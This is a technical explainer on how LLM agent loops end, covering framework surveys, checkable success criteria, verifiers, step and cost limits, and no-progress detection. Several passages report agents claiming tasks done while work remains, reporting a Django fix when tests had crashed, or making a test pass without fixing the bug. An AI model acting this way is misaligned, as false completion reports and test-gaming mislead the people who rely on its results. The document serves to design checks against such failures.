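# When a language model agent should stop: termination conditions a program can check, and whether agents can judge their own work

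## How an agent loop runs and what ends it

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over several steps, with tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, software called the harness runs the tool and sends the output back to the model, which then continues. This cycle is the agent loop. The harness runs the loop and enforces its limits. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which both write and edit software, work this way.

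A termination condition is any rule that ends the loop. Some are success criteria, which define when the task counts as done, such as when every test passes. Others are limits, which end the loop after a set number of steps or attempts, or a set time or cost, whether or not the task is done. Many agents run with no success criterion and stop when the model stops calling tools.

### One run, step by step

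Anthropic gives a short example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a package that lets developers use Claude Code's loop in their own programs. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`.

1. The model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output: three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of its test file. The harness returns both.
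3. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts`, then a second run of `npm test`. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes that it has fixed the bug and requests no tool. The loop ends.

Each item in the list is a step, meaning one model call and the tool calls it requests. The four steps make up one turn, a stretch of agent work that ends when the model hands back control. Vendors define "turn" differently. Anthropic's SDK counts every pass through the loop as a turn, so by its count the run above has four. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply, which may take hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic also uses this longer sense when it describes Claude Code's goal command. A limit of twenty turns can therefore mean twenty model calls or several hundred, so it helps to check which definition applies before setting one.

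The edited `auth.ts` is an attempt, meaning one complete candidate result submitted to a check. The test suite is the verifier, the program, model or person that decides whether a result is acceptable. This test suite is an external check because its verdict comes from running something outside the model.

The loop ended at step 4 because the reply contained no tool call. The harness did not use the test result to decide when to exit, so the loop would also have ended if the model had written the same sentence after step 2, with three tests still failing. A run can also end with an error after the tests have passed. Anthropic's limit counts the final text-only reply, so a limit of three would have cut this run off after the tests had passed, and the harness would have returned the error label `error_max_turns`. That label is the run's terminal state, the recorded reason it ended, and does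 not show whether the task was completed.

### Where a stop comes from

A stop can come from the model, from the harness or from an external check.

The model can signal a stop by leaving out tool calls, by writing an agreed phrase such as "done", or by calling a tool used only to deliver the final answer. Leaving out tool calls is the least explicit of these signals. Bolin notes that the message ending a turn in Codex often answers the request but may also be a follow-up question to the user. The harness can't distinguish these cases from each other, or from one where the model has failed to find a next step. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an example of this ambiguity in the source code of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, which the code defines as "completed the current task".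 The code also has a STUCK status, but a separate detector assigns it, so an agent that stops calling tools halfway through a task is labelled as having completed it.

The harness stops a run when it reaches a limit or meets an error it cannot recover from. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another framework for building agents, lists several such stops: a reply that hits the maximum length and breaks off, a cancellation from outside (such as a timeout or a user pressing stop), and a safety filter that blocks the reply. A failed tool call usually doesn't end the run. The Strands harness returns the error to the model as an ordinary result so the model can try something else. None of these stops indicates whether the work is any good, since a spending limit, for example, can end a run one step before success or long after the agent has stopped making progress.

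With an external check, the harness runs the check itself after the model ends its turn, and starts another turn if the check fails. In Claude Code, a user can set this up with a Stop hook, which runs the user's own script after every turn, as Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains. The tests can be the same as in the example above, but they now run whether or not the model chooses to run them, and their result determines whether the loop ends. The drawback, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that someone has to write new rules of this kind for each task.

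### What seventeen frameworks do

That labour probably helps explain the results of Wang and colleagues' survey of seventeen widely used agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. For each framework, they asked what determines whether the loop continues after a turn and where that signal comes from. They fixed the categories before collecting answers and recorded a quotation from each framework's documentation or source code. In ordinary use, thirteen frameworks rely on a signal from the model, and three leave the decision to the harness. CrewAI remains unclassified because its documentation gives a cap on iterations but no rule for how a run normally ends.

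| What normally ends the loop | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| The model's reply contains no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph (ready-made agent), LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| The model calls a dedicated finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) |
| The model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| The model decides, in a form the documentation leaves open | MetaGPT, Mastra |
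| The harness tests its own state or a counter | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Not documented | CrewAI |

Some of these entries simplify a mixed design. LangGraph also lets developers write the exit rule in code. Several of the thirteen pair the model's signal with a cap; the Vercel AI SDK, for example, stops after twenty steps by default. The three harness-owned designs also differ. Semantic Kernel stops after a maximum number of iterations, five by default, whether or not the task is done. LlamaIndex Workflows stops when part of the workflow returns a special end event, and Dify stops when a condition holds, a maximum count is reached or an exit node runs. In both, the developer can write a rule that checks the actual state of the task, or one that only looks for the word "done" in the model's answer.

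Wang and colleagues picked the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so thirteen out of seventeen is not an estimate of the share among all agent software, and framework defaults change. The count does show that well-known tools commonly leave the decision to the model. Wang and colleagues found further support in the source code of five systems that already run inside products, which they counted separately. These include Home Assistant, which automates homes, and OpenHands. In all five, the loop depends on the presence of tool calls or their results. Three also have a cap: Home Assistant stops after 10 iterations, OpenHands stops after 500, and LiveKit Agents, a framework for voice agents, blocks further tool calls after a maximum number of tool steps. In Pipecat, another voice framework, a tool that returns an empty value triggers no further model call, so the agent falls silent.

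### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Premature completion occurs when a run ends as finished while required work remains. Wang and colleagues give an example from a simulated telecom task in which the agent had to restore a customer's mobile data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5 megabits per second when the model called its `done` tool, and the harness stopped the run.

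An early stop harms whoever relies on the result, because the agent has reported unfinished work as done. If a person reads the result at once, they may only need to ask again. If another program uses it, or nobody looks until the next morning, later work may build on something that does not exist. An early stop is also hard to find afterwards, because the log shows a normal ending.

The first problem with stopping late is the cost, which grows faster than the length of the run. Each model call sends the whole history again, as Bolin explains, so the data sent over a conversation grows with the square of its length. Models process text in short units called tokens, which vendors charge for. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, *n* steps send about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, or 210,000 for twenty steps and 820,000 for forty. Prompt caching reuses the computation for the beginning of the history,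 which makes the cost of running the model grow roughly linearly, but only while that beginning stays exactly the same.

During a long run, an agent can also lose track of the task. When the message history approaches the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in this step, so the agent may continue with an incomplete version of the user's request. An agent that keeps running after meeting its goal may also change a correct result, because the model will usually find something to edit even when no useful work is left.

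Stopping too late and stopping too early need different remedies. A limit caps the work wasted by stopping late, but it doesn't prevent early stops. It even adds some, although these are at least correctly recorded as hitting the limit. Only a verifier can block a premature "done", and it can also make mistakes. It can pass a wrong result (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection).

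| | The result is correct | The result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier passes it** | Correct acceptance: the loop ends with the work done | False acceptance: the loop ends too early, and the log records a success |
| **The verifier fails it** | False rejection: the loop runs on, spends more and may spoil a good result | Correct rejection: the loop runs on, and the model can use the failure to improve |

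The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong results that the verifier passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct results that it fails. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a verifier can have a false rejection rate of zero by passing everything or a false acceptance rate of zero by failing everything.

When a loop ends on the model's own signal, the model that did the work is also the verifier. This is self-evaluation, and every mistaken "done" is a false acceptance. A developer can instead use another language model as the verifier, called a model judge. This separates the judging from the work, but the judge can still accept incorrect work or reject correct work.

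### From a shell loop to goal commands

Wang and colleagues cite *ReAct* for the loop, a 2023 machine learning conference paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues on combining a model's reasoning with actions. In the years that followed, a person usually ran the outer part of the loop. The agent worked for a while and stopped, and the user read the result and typed some version of "keep going".

In July 2025 the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published a way to automate that person. He named it "Ralph Wiggum", after the eager and naive boy in *The Simpsons*. The newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* quotes him describing it as, in its purest form, a loop in Bash, a common command-line language. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, which dates the post, reproduces the command, which in simplified form is `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | agent; done`. The shell passes a file of instructions to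 a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, then repeats this with the same file. The colon is a condition that is always true, so the loop has no termination condition.

Ralph thus keeps early stopping from ending the work, because the shell starts another turn each time the model ends one. But an agent can also run too long, which Huntley calls "overbaking", according to HumanLayer. An agent left in the loop too long begins to produce things nobody requested, such as support for post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers).

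Within a year the large vendors had built the outer loop into their products, along with conditions for ending it. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a command, `/goal`, that keeps the agent working across turns until a stated outcome holds or another stopping condition applies, such as an exhausted budget or a blocker that needs the user. OpenAI introduced the command in Codex 0.128.0, and Willison (2026), writing on 30 April in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Claude Code followed with a command of the same name in version 2.1.139, which Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) lists among that week's releases. By 7 June the practice was called loop engineering, which Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, described as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent.

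Both commands keep Ralph's restart and add a success criterion, which Ralph lacked. In Codex, the working model may mark its own goal complete once the evidence supports it, while in Claude Code a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the goal has been met.

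## Writing success criteria that a program can check

A goal command restarts the agent until a stated condition holds, so the wording of the condition affects when the agent stops. If the condition is "Make the importer faster", the model has to decide what counts as faster. A program can check "The import tests exit with code 0" by running the tests and reading the exit code, which leaves much less to the model's judgment.

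### A check with three results

A success criterion that a program can check is a function that takes the observable state and returns pass, fail or "could not be run". The observable state is anything a program can read or measure, such as files, database rows, or the output and running time of a command. The agent's loop may end as a success only when the function returns pass.

"Could not be run" covers every case where the check produced no evidence about the work, such as when the database was down or the test runner crashed before the first test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats this as an infrastructure error, so the work can't move on, but the harness may retry the check. Counting the error as a pass would let unchecked work through, while counting it as a fail may lead the model to try to fix correct code.

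*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Its edit used a name without importing it, in a function that the test runner also calls during startup. Both test suites crashed before reaching the selected tests, but the agent still reported the bug as fixed. Gao then restored the original function during startup only, so that the tests could run, and they failed.

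This case complicates Jarmak's rule, because the agent's edit made the check crash and a retry would have crashed the same way. To find the cause, the harness can run the check on the version before the edit. If the check runs there, the edit probably broke it, and the model needs to see the error message. If it crashes there too, someone has to repair the check.

Most criteria combine several checks. A criterion passes if every check passes and fails if any check fails. If no check fails but at least one could not run, the criterion's result is "could not run".

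### What each kind of check establishes

The simplest check reads an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success. Jarmak warns that a test runner can return 0 after finding no tests, and that a chain of shell commands can hide a failure. In `npm test | tail`, for example, the shell normally reports the exit code of `tail`, which only trims the output. So the check should also confirm that the intended work took place. Jarmak's sample contract requires exit code 0, a results file and a finished package, both non-empty. It also sets a 12-minute limit and denies network access.

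*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, graded 113 executions that had passed a gate on exit codes and required files. Of these, 33 still broke a requirement that caps the score.

A test suite shows that a program behaves as expected on the inputs the tests try. Other inputs can still fail. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 184 wrong submissions followed a passing test run and a claim of success, and in 93 of them that run was the project's own suite. A test can also pass for the wrong reason. Gao describes a Django bug in which `flush`, which should send waiting text immediately, did nothing. One agent made every `write` flush but left `flush` broken. The test passed because it only checked for a flush at some point during the run.

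Schema validation compares data with a formal description of its shape, such as which fields must be present and what type each has. It catches a missing date, but not an invoice total of 0 when the real total is 4,312. Projects can also add their own rules. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) suggests rejecting any database change that drops a column without a backfill step, which fills in the data that the new structure needs. A program can detect a missing backfill step, but not one that copies the wrong data.

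When the task changes something outside a codebase, the check can query the final state. In the telecom task where the agent stopped at 27.5 megabits per second, one speed reading after the `done` call would have shown that the work was unfinished. But a query only shows the state at the time it runs, so it could pass even if the agent had made the line fast by moving the customer to a more expensive plan. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents whose workspace changes while they work, therefore also checks the history of events. Under its strict standard, an agent succeeds only if the task checks pass on the final state, specified behaviour still works and no forbidden effect occurred.

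A measured threshold compares a number, such as a loading time or a file size, with a limit. The measurement covers one input on one machine, and correctness needs a separate check. In OpenAI's example, a shop's p95 checkout latency, the time within which 95 percent of requests finish, must fall below 120 milliseconds. A drop from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't meet the goal, and neither does a drop below 120 if the correctness tests now fail.

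For rewrites and migrations, the check can compare the new program's output with a reference, either a stored result accepted as correct or the old program's output on the same inputs. If the reference contains a mistake, the new program has to reproduce it to pass. Unless the comparison ignores harmless differences, such as the order of rows, it will also reject correct output.

A formal proof can show that a program meets a formal specification for every input. The agent writes the proof, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. If it only requires a sorting function to return a list in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The check must also reject incomplete proofs, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing and only prints a warning.

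### The verification ladder

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks verifiers in five levels, with level 1 the most rigorous. Macedo also classified the fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of agent loops, by the level each one mainly relies on.

| Level | What decides | Loops out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | An assertion, an exit code or a stored correct output | 25 |
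| 2. Rule | A linter (a program that scans code for known mistakes), a schema or a written policy | 10 |
| 3. Delayed field truth | Tests, a deployment or a customer's response | 3 |
| 4. Model judge | A language model that scores the result against a rubric | 11 |
| 5. Human checkpoint | A person who approves the result | 1 |

Macedo calls levels 1 and 2 the autonomous zone because these checks give an immediate answer with nobody present. The main rule is not to present a model's opinion as a deterministic result. Only a person or a model can judge whether code is easy to read, so a condition such as "the tests pass and the code is easy to read" belongs at level 4 or 5, even though an exit code shows whether the tests pass.

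The ranking mixes how fast and repeatable a check is with how much it establishes. Macedo groups tests with deployments as real but slow evidence, yet many test suites finish in seconds and report through an exit code, which would put them at level 1. A linter returns the same result every time, but a person reading the code may notice that the code solves the wrong problem. The ranking is more helpful for deciding how far a loop can run unattended than how much to trust its result.

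The counts come from one author's reading of one catalogue, and Macedo didn't run the loops. By that reading, 35 of 50 published loops rely mainly on levels 1 and 2, but the counts don't measure whether those loops work better.

### Wording the condition

A good condition specifies the end state, the command that proves it, and anything that must not change. Anthropic recommends these three parts for Claude Code's goal command. OpenAI recommends six parts for Codex, and the first three are much the same as Anthropic's.

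| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End state | One measurable result, such as an empty queue | The outcome that should be true at the end |
| Proof | A stated check, such as "`npm test` exits 0" | A test, benchmark, report or other evidence |
| What must not change | For example, no other test file | Whatever must not get worse |
| Allowed files, tools and data | Not listed | Listed |
| How to choose the next attempt | Not listed | Listed |
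| What to do when blocked | Not listed, but the evaluating model can declare the goal impossible | Stop and report what would unblock the work |

In both products, the text of the goal is also the agent's first instruction, so OpenAI's extra parts could be useful in Claude Code too, where a condition can be up to 4,000 characters long. Anthropic also requires the condition to describe something that the working model's output will show, because the model that evaluates the goal cannot run commands or open files.

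OpenAI also advises against goals that are too narrow or too broad. "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault is in another package that the checkout depends on, and "improve the whole system" is too broad to check. A better goal is to make the checkout test suite pass on the current branch without changing how the public interface behaves.

Success criteria can easily omit what must not change. OpenAI's *Prompting*, another page of the Codex documentation, suggests a goal of migrating a codebase from JavaScript to TypeScript, a version of the language with type checking. The app should compile in strict mode without explicit `any` types, which turn the checking off. A compiler and a code search can verify this, but an agent could also satisfy it by deleting half the features, because the goal doesn't require the app to behave as before. Another example on the page is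 a home page that becomes interactive in under one second, but it doesn't specify a measuring tool or a device.

Careful wording specifies what evidence the model should look for, but it doesn't make the harness run anything. In both goal commands, a model still decides whether the condition holds.

### Who runs the check, and on which files

When an agent edits its code after the tests pass, the result applies only to the earlier version. Jarmak's rule is that a pass never carries over to a later version, however small the change. Gao applies the same rule by counting a completion as supported only when the latest pass of each named check matches the digest of the final source. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the files' contents, and any edit changes it.

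The harness can follow this rule by running the final check itself:

1. When the model ends its turn, the harness copies the source files into a clean folder and computes their digest.
2. It adds the original tests, benchmark data and check script from a place where the agent cannot write.
3. It runs the check with a time limit and no network access.
4. It stores the result with the digest and accepts only that version.

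The clean folder matters because files and running processes left over from one attempt can affect the next, as Jarmak notes. The original tests matter because an agent that can edit a test can make it pass without fixing anything. The evaluator in *AgentSWE* also makes the submitted folder read-only, so the program cannot alter itself during the check. Some submissions crashed because they tried to install packages in that folder, which the task had forbidden.

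The agent should still be able to run a copy of the tests as it works, so that it can find its mistakes. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* distinguishes these repeated checks from a final check once the agent believes it has finished.

Even when the test files are protected, the check still depends partly on the agent's work, because a test has to run the code it is testing. In Gao's Django case, the agent's edit stopped the tests from running even though the test files were unchanged.

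In Claude Code, a Stop hook can run the final check, but a broken check lets the agent stop. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, exit code 2 keeps the agent working, while exit code 1, a missing script or a timeout (ten minutes by default) lets the turn end. Many test runners return 1 when a test fails, so if a user registers the test command itself as the hook, the agent may stop while tests are failing. The setting `onFailure: "block"` makes other hooks block the action when they break, but it has no effect on Stop hooks because the agent cannot repair a hook that won't run.

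A wrapper script can return all three results if it exits with 0 and prints its verdict as JSON, a structured text format:

- For a pass, it prints nothing, and the turn ends.
- For a fail, it prints `"decision": "block"` with a reason, and the agent continues with that reason in view.
- For a check that could not run, it prints `"continue": false` with a `stopReason`, which ends the run and tells the user why.

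The agent stops even if the wrapper crashes, so anyone using the work should look for a recorded pass and not treat the end of the run as proof of success.

### Making the CSV importer faster

Suppose a user asks an agent to "make the CSV importer faster", where the importer loads tables stored as plain text into a database. The user hasn't specified which file should load faster, how fast is enough or what has to keep working. A program could check these three conditions instead: the import tests exit with code 0, a fixed file of 100,000 rows loads in under 30 seconds in each of three runs, and no test file has changed.

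For a project written in Python that uses the test runner pytest and the version control system Git, the harness could read the results like this:

| Part | Pass | Fail | Could not be run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import tests | `pytest tests/importer` exits with 0 | It exits with 1 because a test failed | Any other code, such as 5 when pytest finds no tests |
| Loading time | All 100,000 rows arrive in under 30 seconds, three times | A run is too slow, crashes the importer or loses rows | The database won't start, or the fixed file is missing |
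| Test files | `git diff --quiet START -- tests` exits with 0 | It exits with 1 because a file differs | Any other code, such as when Git cannot find the starting version |

`START` stands for the version the agent began with. The Git command doesn't list untracked files. In pytest, a new file called `conftest.py` can change how every test runs, so the harness should also reject new files in that folder. The row count is needed because an importer could meet the time limit by skipping half the file. The user has to set the 30-second limit because they know how long people are willing to wait.

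The harness should run the whole check once before the agent starts. On the untouched code, the tests should pass and the loading-time check should fail. If the loading-time check already passes, either there is nothing to do or the file is too small to show the problem. If a test already fails, the agent has to deal with a bug unrelated to speed. Macedo recommends a similar precaution for tests written to catch a bug: they should fail before the fix and pass after it.

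The criterion still permits an importer that is fast because it uses ten times as much memory. If memory use matters, the user has to add a limit on it.

### Handling noisy timings

The same importer takes a different time on each run, depending on what else the machine is doing and which data is already in memory. The user can reduce this noise by reserving one machine for the benchmark and discarding the first run. The criterion also has to state how to combine the runs that remain. If each run has the same chance of finishing under 30 seconds, and the runs do not affect each other, the chance of passing is:

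| Chance that one run is fast enough | All three runs must pass | Two of three must pass | One of three must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3% | 27% |

If one good run out of three were enough, an importer that misses the time limit half the time would pass 88 percent of the time. Requiring all three runs to meet the limit cuts this to 13 percent, but an importer that is fast enough nine times out of ten would then fail more than a quarter of its checks. The stricter rule seems better here because the agent can respond to a rejection by making the importer faster, and one that usually takes 24 seconds will rarely miss a 30-second limit.

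Repeating the check until it passes would undo the strictness because, as Jarmak points out, the harness would then select versions that passed by luck. Each version should get one verdict, and the harness should measure again only if the check could not run. Very uneven timings can count as a check that could not run. For instance, the rule might discard a measurement if the slowest run takes over 20 percent longer than the fastest, and allow at most two repeats. The user has to set this rule in advance, as OpenAI also advises for flaky benchmarks, because otherwise the agent can choose whichever measurement helps it.

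Ordinary tests can be noisy too. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of automated builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 3.2 percent of the builds, and about 68 percent of those gave a different result on the same code. Developers chose which builds to rerun, presumably often because they doubted the result, so the 68 percent figure doesn't apply to builds in general.

### A research report

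A program can check a research report's form and some of its facts. It can confirm that every required section exists and contains text, that every citation has an entry in the list of sources and that every link opens. It can also search a cited page for a quotation or recalculate a total from the data. These checks also need the third value. A page that no longer exists is a fail, but when a site blocks automated visitors, the program can't tell whether the citation is wrong.

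Passing these checks doesn't establish that the report is sound. A link can open a real page that doesn't support the claim, and a program that checks the cited sources won't detect an important study the report omits. Jarmak says that work with no executable test, such as a design proposal, needs a separate judgement process.

OpenAI's guide narrows this gap by setting the standard of evidence before the work begins. Its example is a goal to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper about neural networks that learn trading strategies. The agent, Codex, had to list the paper's claims, link each one to evidence, and separate what it had confirmed from what it had only approximated or could not test. It reproduced a reference price, a result that a program can check against the published number. It could not repeat the training exactly because the paper doesn't include the random seeds or the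 saved models.

A program can check that every claim in such a report has a label and a link to evidence, but deciding whether "confirmed" is the right label takes judgement. When the program's checks pass, the harness should therefore record the report only as ready for review.

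## Limits on steps, time and cost, and detecting a lack of progress

An agent told to repeat until a check passes can run forever, because the check may never pass. If the database on the user's machine needs 40 seconds just to write 100,000 rows, no edit to the CSV importer will bring the loading time under 30 seconds. The check correctly fails every attempt, and the harness starts another turn each time. The same happens when the task is possible but too hard for the model, or when the check contains a mistake.

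### Why a counter always ends the loop

A fixed limit on the number of rounds forces a loop to end, provided the limit can't be switched off. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives a short proof of this for a loop in which a Writer drafts an answer, a Critic comments on it and the Writer revises. The harness stops the loop when the Critic approves, the drafts stop changing, a quality score stops rising, or the round number *t* reaches a maximum *T*. A developer can turn off the first three rules but not the maximum.

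1. The round number rises by exactly one in every round.
2. Whenever *t* ≥ *T*, the stopping function returns "stop", regardless of the drafts, the comments and the scores.
3. The loop therefore ends in round *T* at the latest.

The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if someone picks the drafts to keep the loop going. Shrivastava withdrew the project's earlier claim that successive drafts must converge on a single answer, because nobody has proved that each revision brings the drafts closer together.

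The proof assumes that every round finishes. If a command hangs in round 2, the run continues without ever reaching round *T*. The counter must also increase on every pass, because the cap doesn't limit retries that aren't counted. The position of the rule in the code also matters. In Shrivastava's simplified listing, an early return skips the rule in round 1, so the function alone would let a loop with a cap of one round run twice. The surrounding loop prevents this by applying the same cap.

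### What each limit leaves open

Each kind of limit bounds one quantity and leaves others free, so most runs need more than one.

| Limit | What it leaves open | Where the harness should test it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The length and price of each model call, and tools that hang | Before every model call |
| Attempts | The number of steps within one attempt | In the outer loop, after each check |
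| Time | The cost, if several agents work in parallel | In a separate timer that can kill a running tool |
| Tokens | Price differences between models, and what the tools cost | After every reply, summed over all agents |
| Money | Time spent waiting, and any charges the harness doesn't track | After every reply, summed over all agents |

A step limit is the easiest limit to add. Vercel's AI SDK has a 20-step default for its standard agent but not for `WorkflowAgent`, according to the company's *Loop Control*. Developers can combine several conditions, and the loop ends when any of them is met. Despite its name, the ready-made condition `isLoopFinished()` never triggers, and using it removes the 20-step limit. For a cost limit, Vercel shows a function that adds up the tokens from all steps, multiplies them by a price and stops the loop when the result exceeds $0.50.

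Limits on tokens and money always allow some overshoot, because the harness can only measure a reply's usage after it arrives. Strands Agents offers limits on steps, output tokens and total tokens, and checks them before each new model call. One long reply can therefore exceed the token limit, and any tools it requested still run. Anthropic's Agent SDK has a dollar limit, which a run can exceed by up to the cost of one response plus whatever sub-agents spend before they stop. A user who can't spend more than $10 should therefore set the limit somewhat lower.

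A time limit only works if the harness can interrupt whatever is running. In Strands Agents, for example, a second thread can wait 30 seconds and then cancel the agent. But in the Python version, most tools run to the end before the cancellation takes effect, so a hanging test command can run past the limit. The command needs its own time limit, and the harness has to kill the process when that limit expires.

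The effect of a limit also depends on when its counter restarts. Strands resets its counters on every call to the agent, so an outer loop that calls an agent five times with a limit of 20 steps per call allows 100 steps in total. In Anthropic's SDK, the turn count restarts for a message that was queued when the limit was reached, but the spending total carries over between messages.

### Sub-agents and nested retries

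Limits multiply when loops contain other loops, so several modest limits can allow a total that nobody chose. Suppose the harness allows five attempts of 40 steps each, or 200 model calls. If every step can also start a sub-agent, which handles part of the task and has its own limit of 20 steps, the sub-agents can add 4,000 calls, for a total of 4,200. If the software that contacts the model sends each failed request up to three times, the total can reach 12,600 requests.

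Macedo recommends a ceiling that accounts for this multiplication, and a rule that no inner loop may start the loop that called it. A single budget shared by all agents is simpler, and Anthropic's dollar limit works this way. Once spending reaches the cap, the SDK blocks new sub-agents and stops those running in the background. A similar limit built on the SDK's `usage` field would miss the sub-agents, because that field covers only the main loop. The `modelUsage` field includes the sub-agents too.

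Retries need their own limits. When a program requires an answer in a fixed data format, for example, the model may need several tries to produce one that fits. Anthropic has a separate error label, `error_max_structured_output_retries`, for runs that use up their retries.

### Unbounded loops in published projects

Most agent frameworks offer limits, but developers can leave them out or put them in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IAL-Scan, a tool that checks a project's source code, without running it, for loops that can repeat model or tool calls with no effective limit.

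1. It translates the project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. This works for eight frameworks.
2. It connects these elements in a graph. Some connections never appear as a direct call in the code, such as a tool that the framework runs when the model requests it.
3. It searches the graph for cycles, meaning paths that lead back to where they began.
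4. It keeps cycles that a normal start of the agent can reach and that repeat costly actions or keep adding to stored data.
5. It discards a cycle if an effective limit covers all of it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 Python projects, and it found 340 possible unbounded loops in 264 of them. GPT-5.5 then filtered these to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. The loops in the other six reports had limits that were hard to spot, such as a framework default of three iterations.

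Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. In a project called LiteRAG, a planner requests a plan from the model until the reply has the right format, discarding the error after each failed attempt. Another 16 cases involved unlimited tool calling. For example, when an assistant published by NVIDIA receives an empty reply, it adds a request for real output to the conversation and calls the model again, so each retry sends more text than the last. The pattern in 14 other cases was a conversation between agents with no limit on turns.

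Hou and colleagues also warn that a limit on an inner agent doesn't limit the outer loop that calls it. If an evaluator sends work back to an agent that may take ten turns, each round ends within ten turns, but the number of rounds is unlimited.

The 47 projects make up 0.7 percent of the sample, but the true share with the problem is probably higher. When the researchers checked 239 places that two simpler model-based methods had flagged but IAL-Scan had not, they found seven more unbounded loops. Nobody knows how many all three methods missed. The filtering also varied between runs, with two repeats keeping 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. However, the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, so they showed that nothing forces the loops to stop but did not observe them running forever.

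### Detecting a lack of progress

With a limit of 200 steps, a stuck agent can waste most of them. A no-progress detector ends the run earlier by checking for signs that further work changes nothing, though the usual signs are all imperfect.

| Sign | When it fires wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a tool call | The agent is waiting for a build, or rerunning tests after an edit | Calls that differ only in a detail, or two calls in alternation |
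| The files stay the same | The agent is reading code, or changing a database | Edits that achieve nothing |
| The check returns the same result | The fix needs several edits before any test passes | Failures that vary because of noise |
| Successive drafts have nearly the same meaning | A small edit matters, such as an added "not" | An agent that switches between two different answers |

Better comparisons avoid some of these mistakes. A repeated call is much stronger evidence of a lack of progress if its output is also the same and no file has changed in between. The harness can store the digest of every earlier version of a file to detect when an agent makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again. It can also compare the list of failing tests between runs, because going from nine failures to two is progress even though the exit code is still 1.

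Waiting has to be handled separately. Claude Code's goal command doesn't evaluate the goal while a background command or sub-agent is running. According to Anthropic, after 30 minutes it prompts the model to check the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next reminder comes an hour later, and further reminders follow every two hours.

Both goal commands also treat a turn without tool calls as a sign of no progress. OpenAI's Codex does not start the next automatic turn after one such turn, while Claude Code ends the loop after several in a row and leaves the goal set. This stops an agent that only writes text, but not one that keeps calling tools without making progress, for example by running the same failing test twenty times.

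A single sign of stalled progress can be misleading, so a detector normally requires several in a row. Macedo's example loop for improving test coverage stops after two rounds without progress.

### What one detector saved

Shrivastava measured how well comparing drafts works. A small model turns each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two drafts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The detector stops the loop when the distance is below 0.06 for two comparisons in a row, so it can stop no earlier than round 3.

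The experiment used 60 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one text. Shrivastava generated six rounds of drafts for each question and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so chance differences between drafts could not affect the comparison of the rules. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 1.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
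|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| All signals, with a quality rating every round | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Best-rated round, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

The detector saved 38 percent of the tokens with almost no change in the average score, though the scores varied too much to rule out a loss of 0.02. A fixed limit of three rounds saved more tokens at about the same quality, and stopping after the first draft scored highest of all the practical rules. So the experiment supports running fewer rounds, but it doesn't show that the detector is better than a lower cap. These questions have short answers that gain little from revision, and Shrivastava expects longer writing tasks to be a better test.

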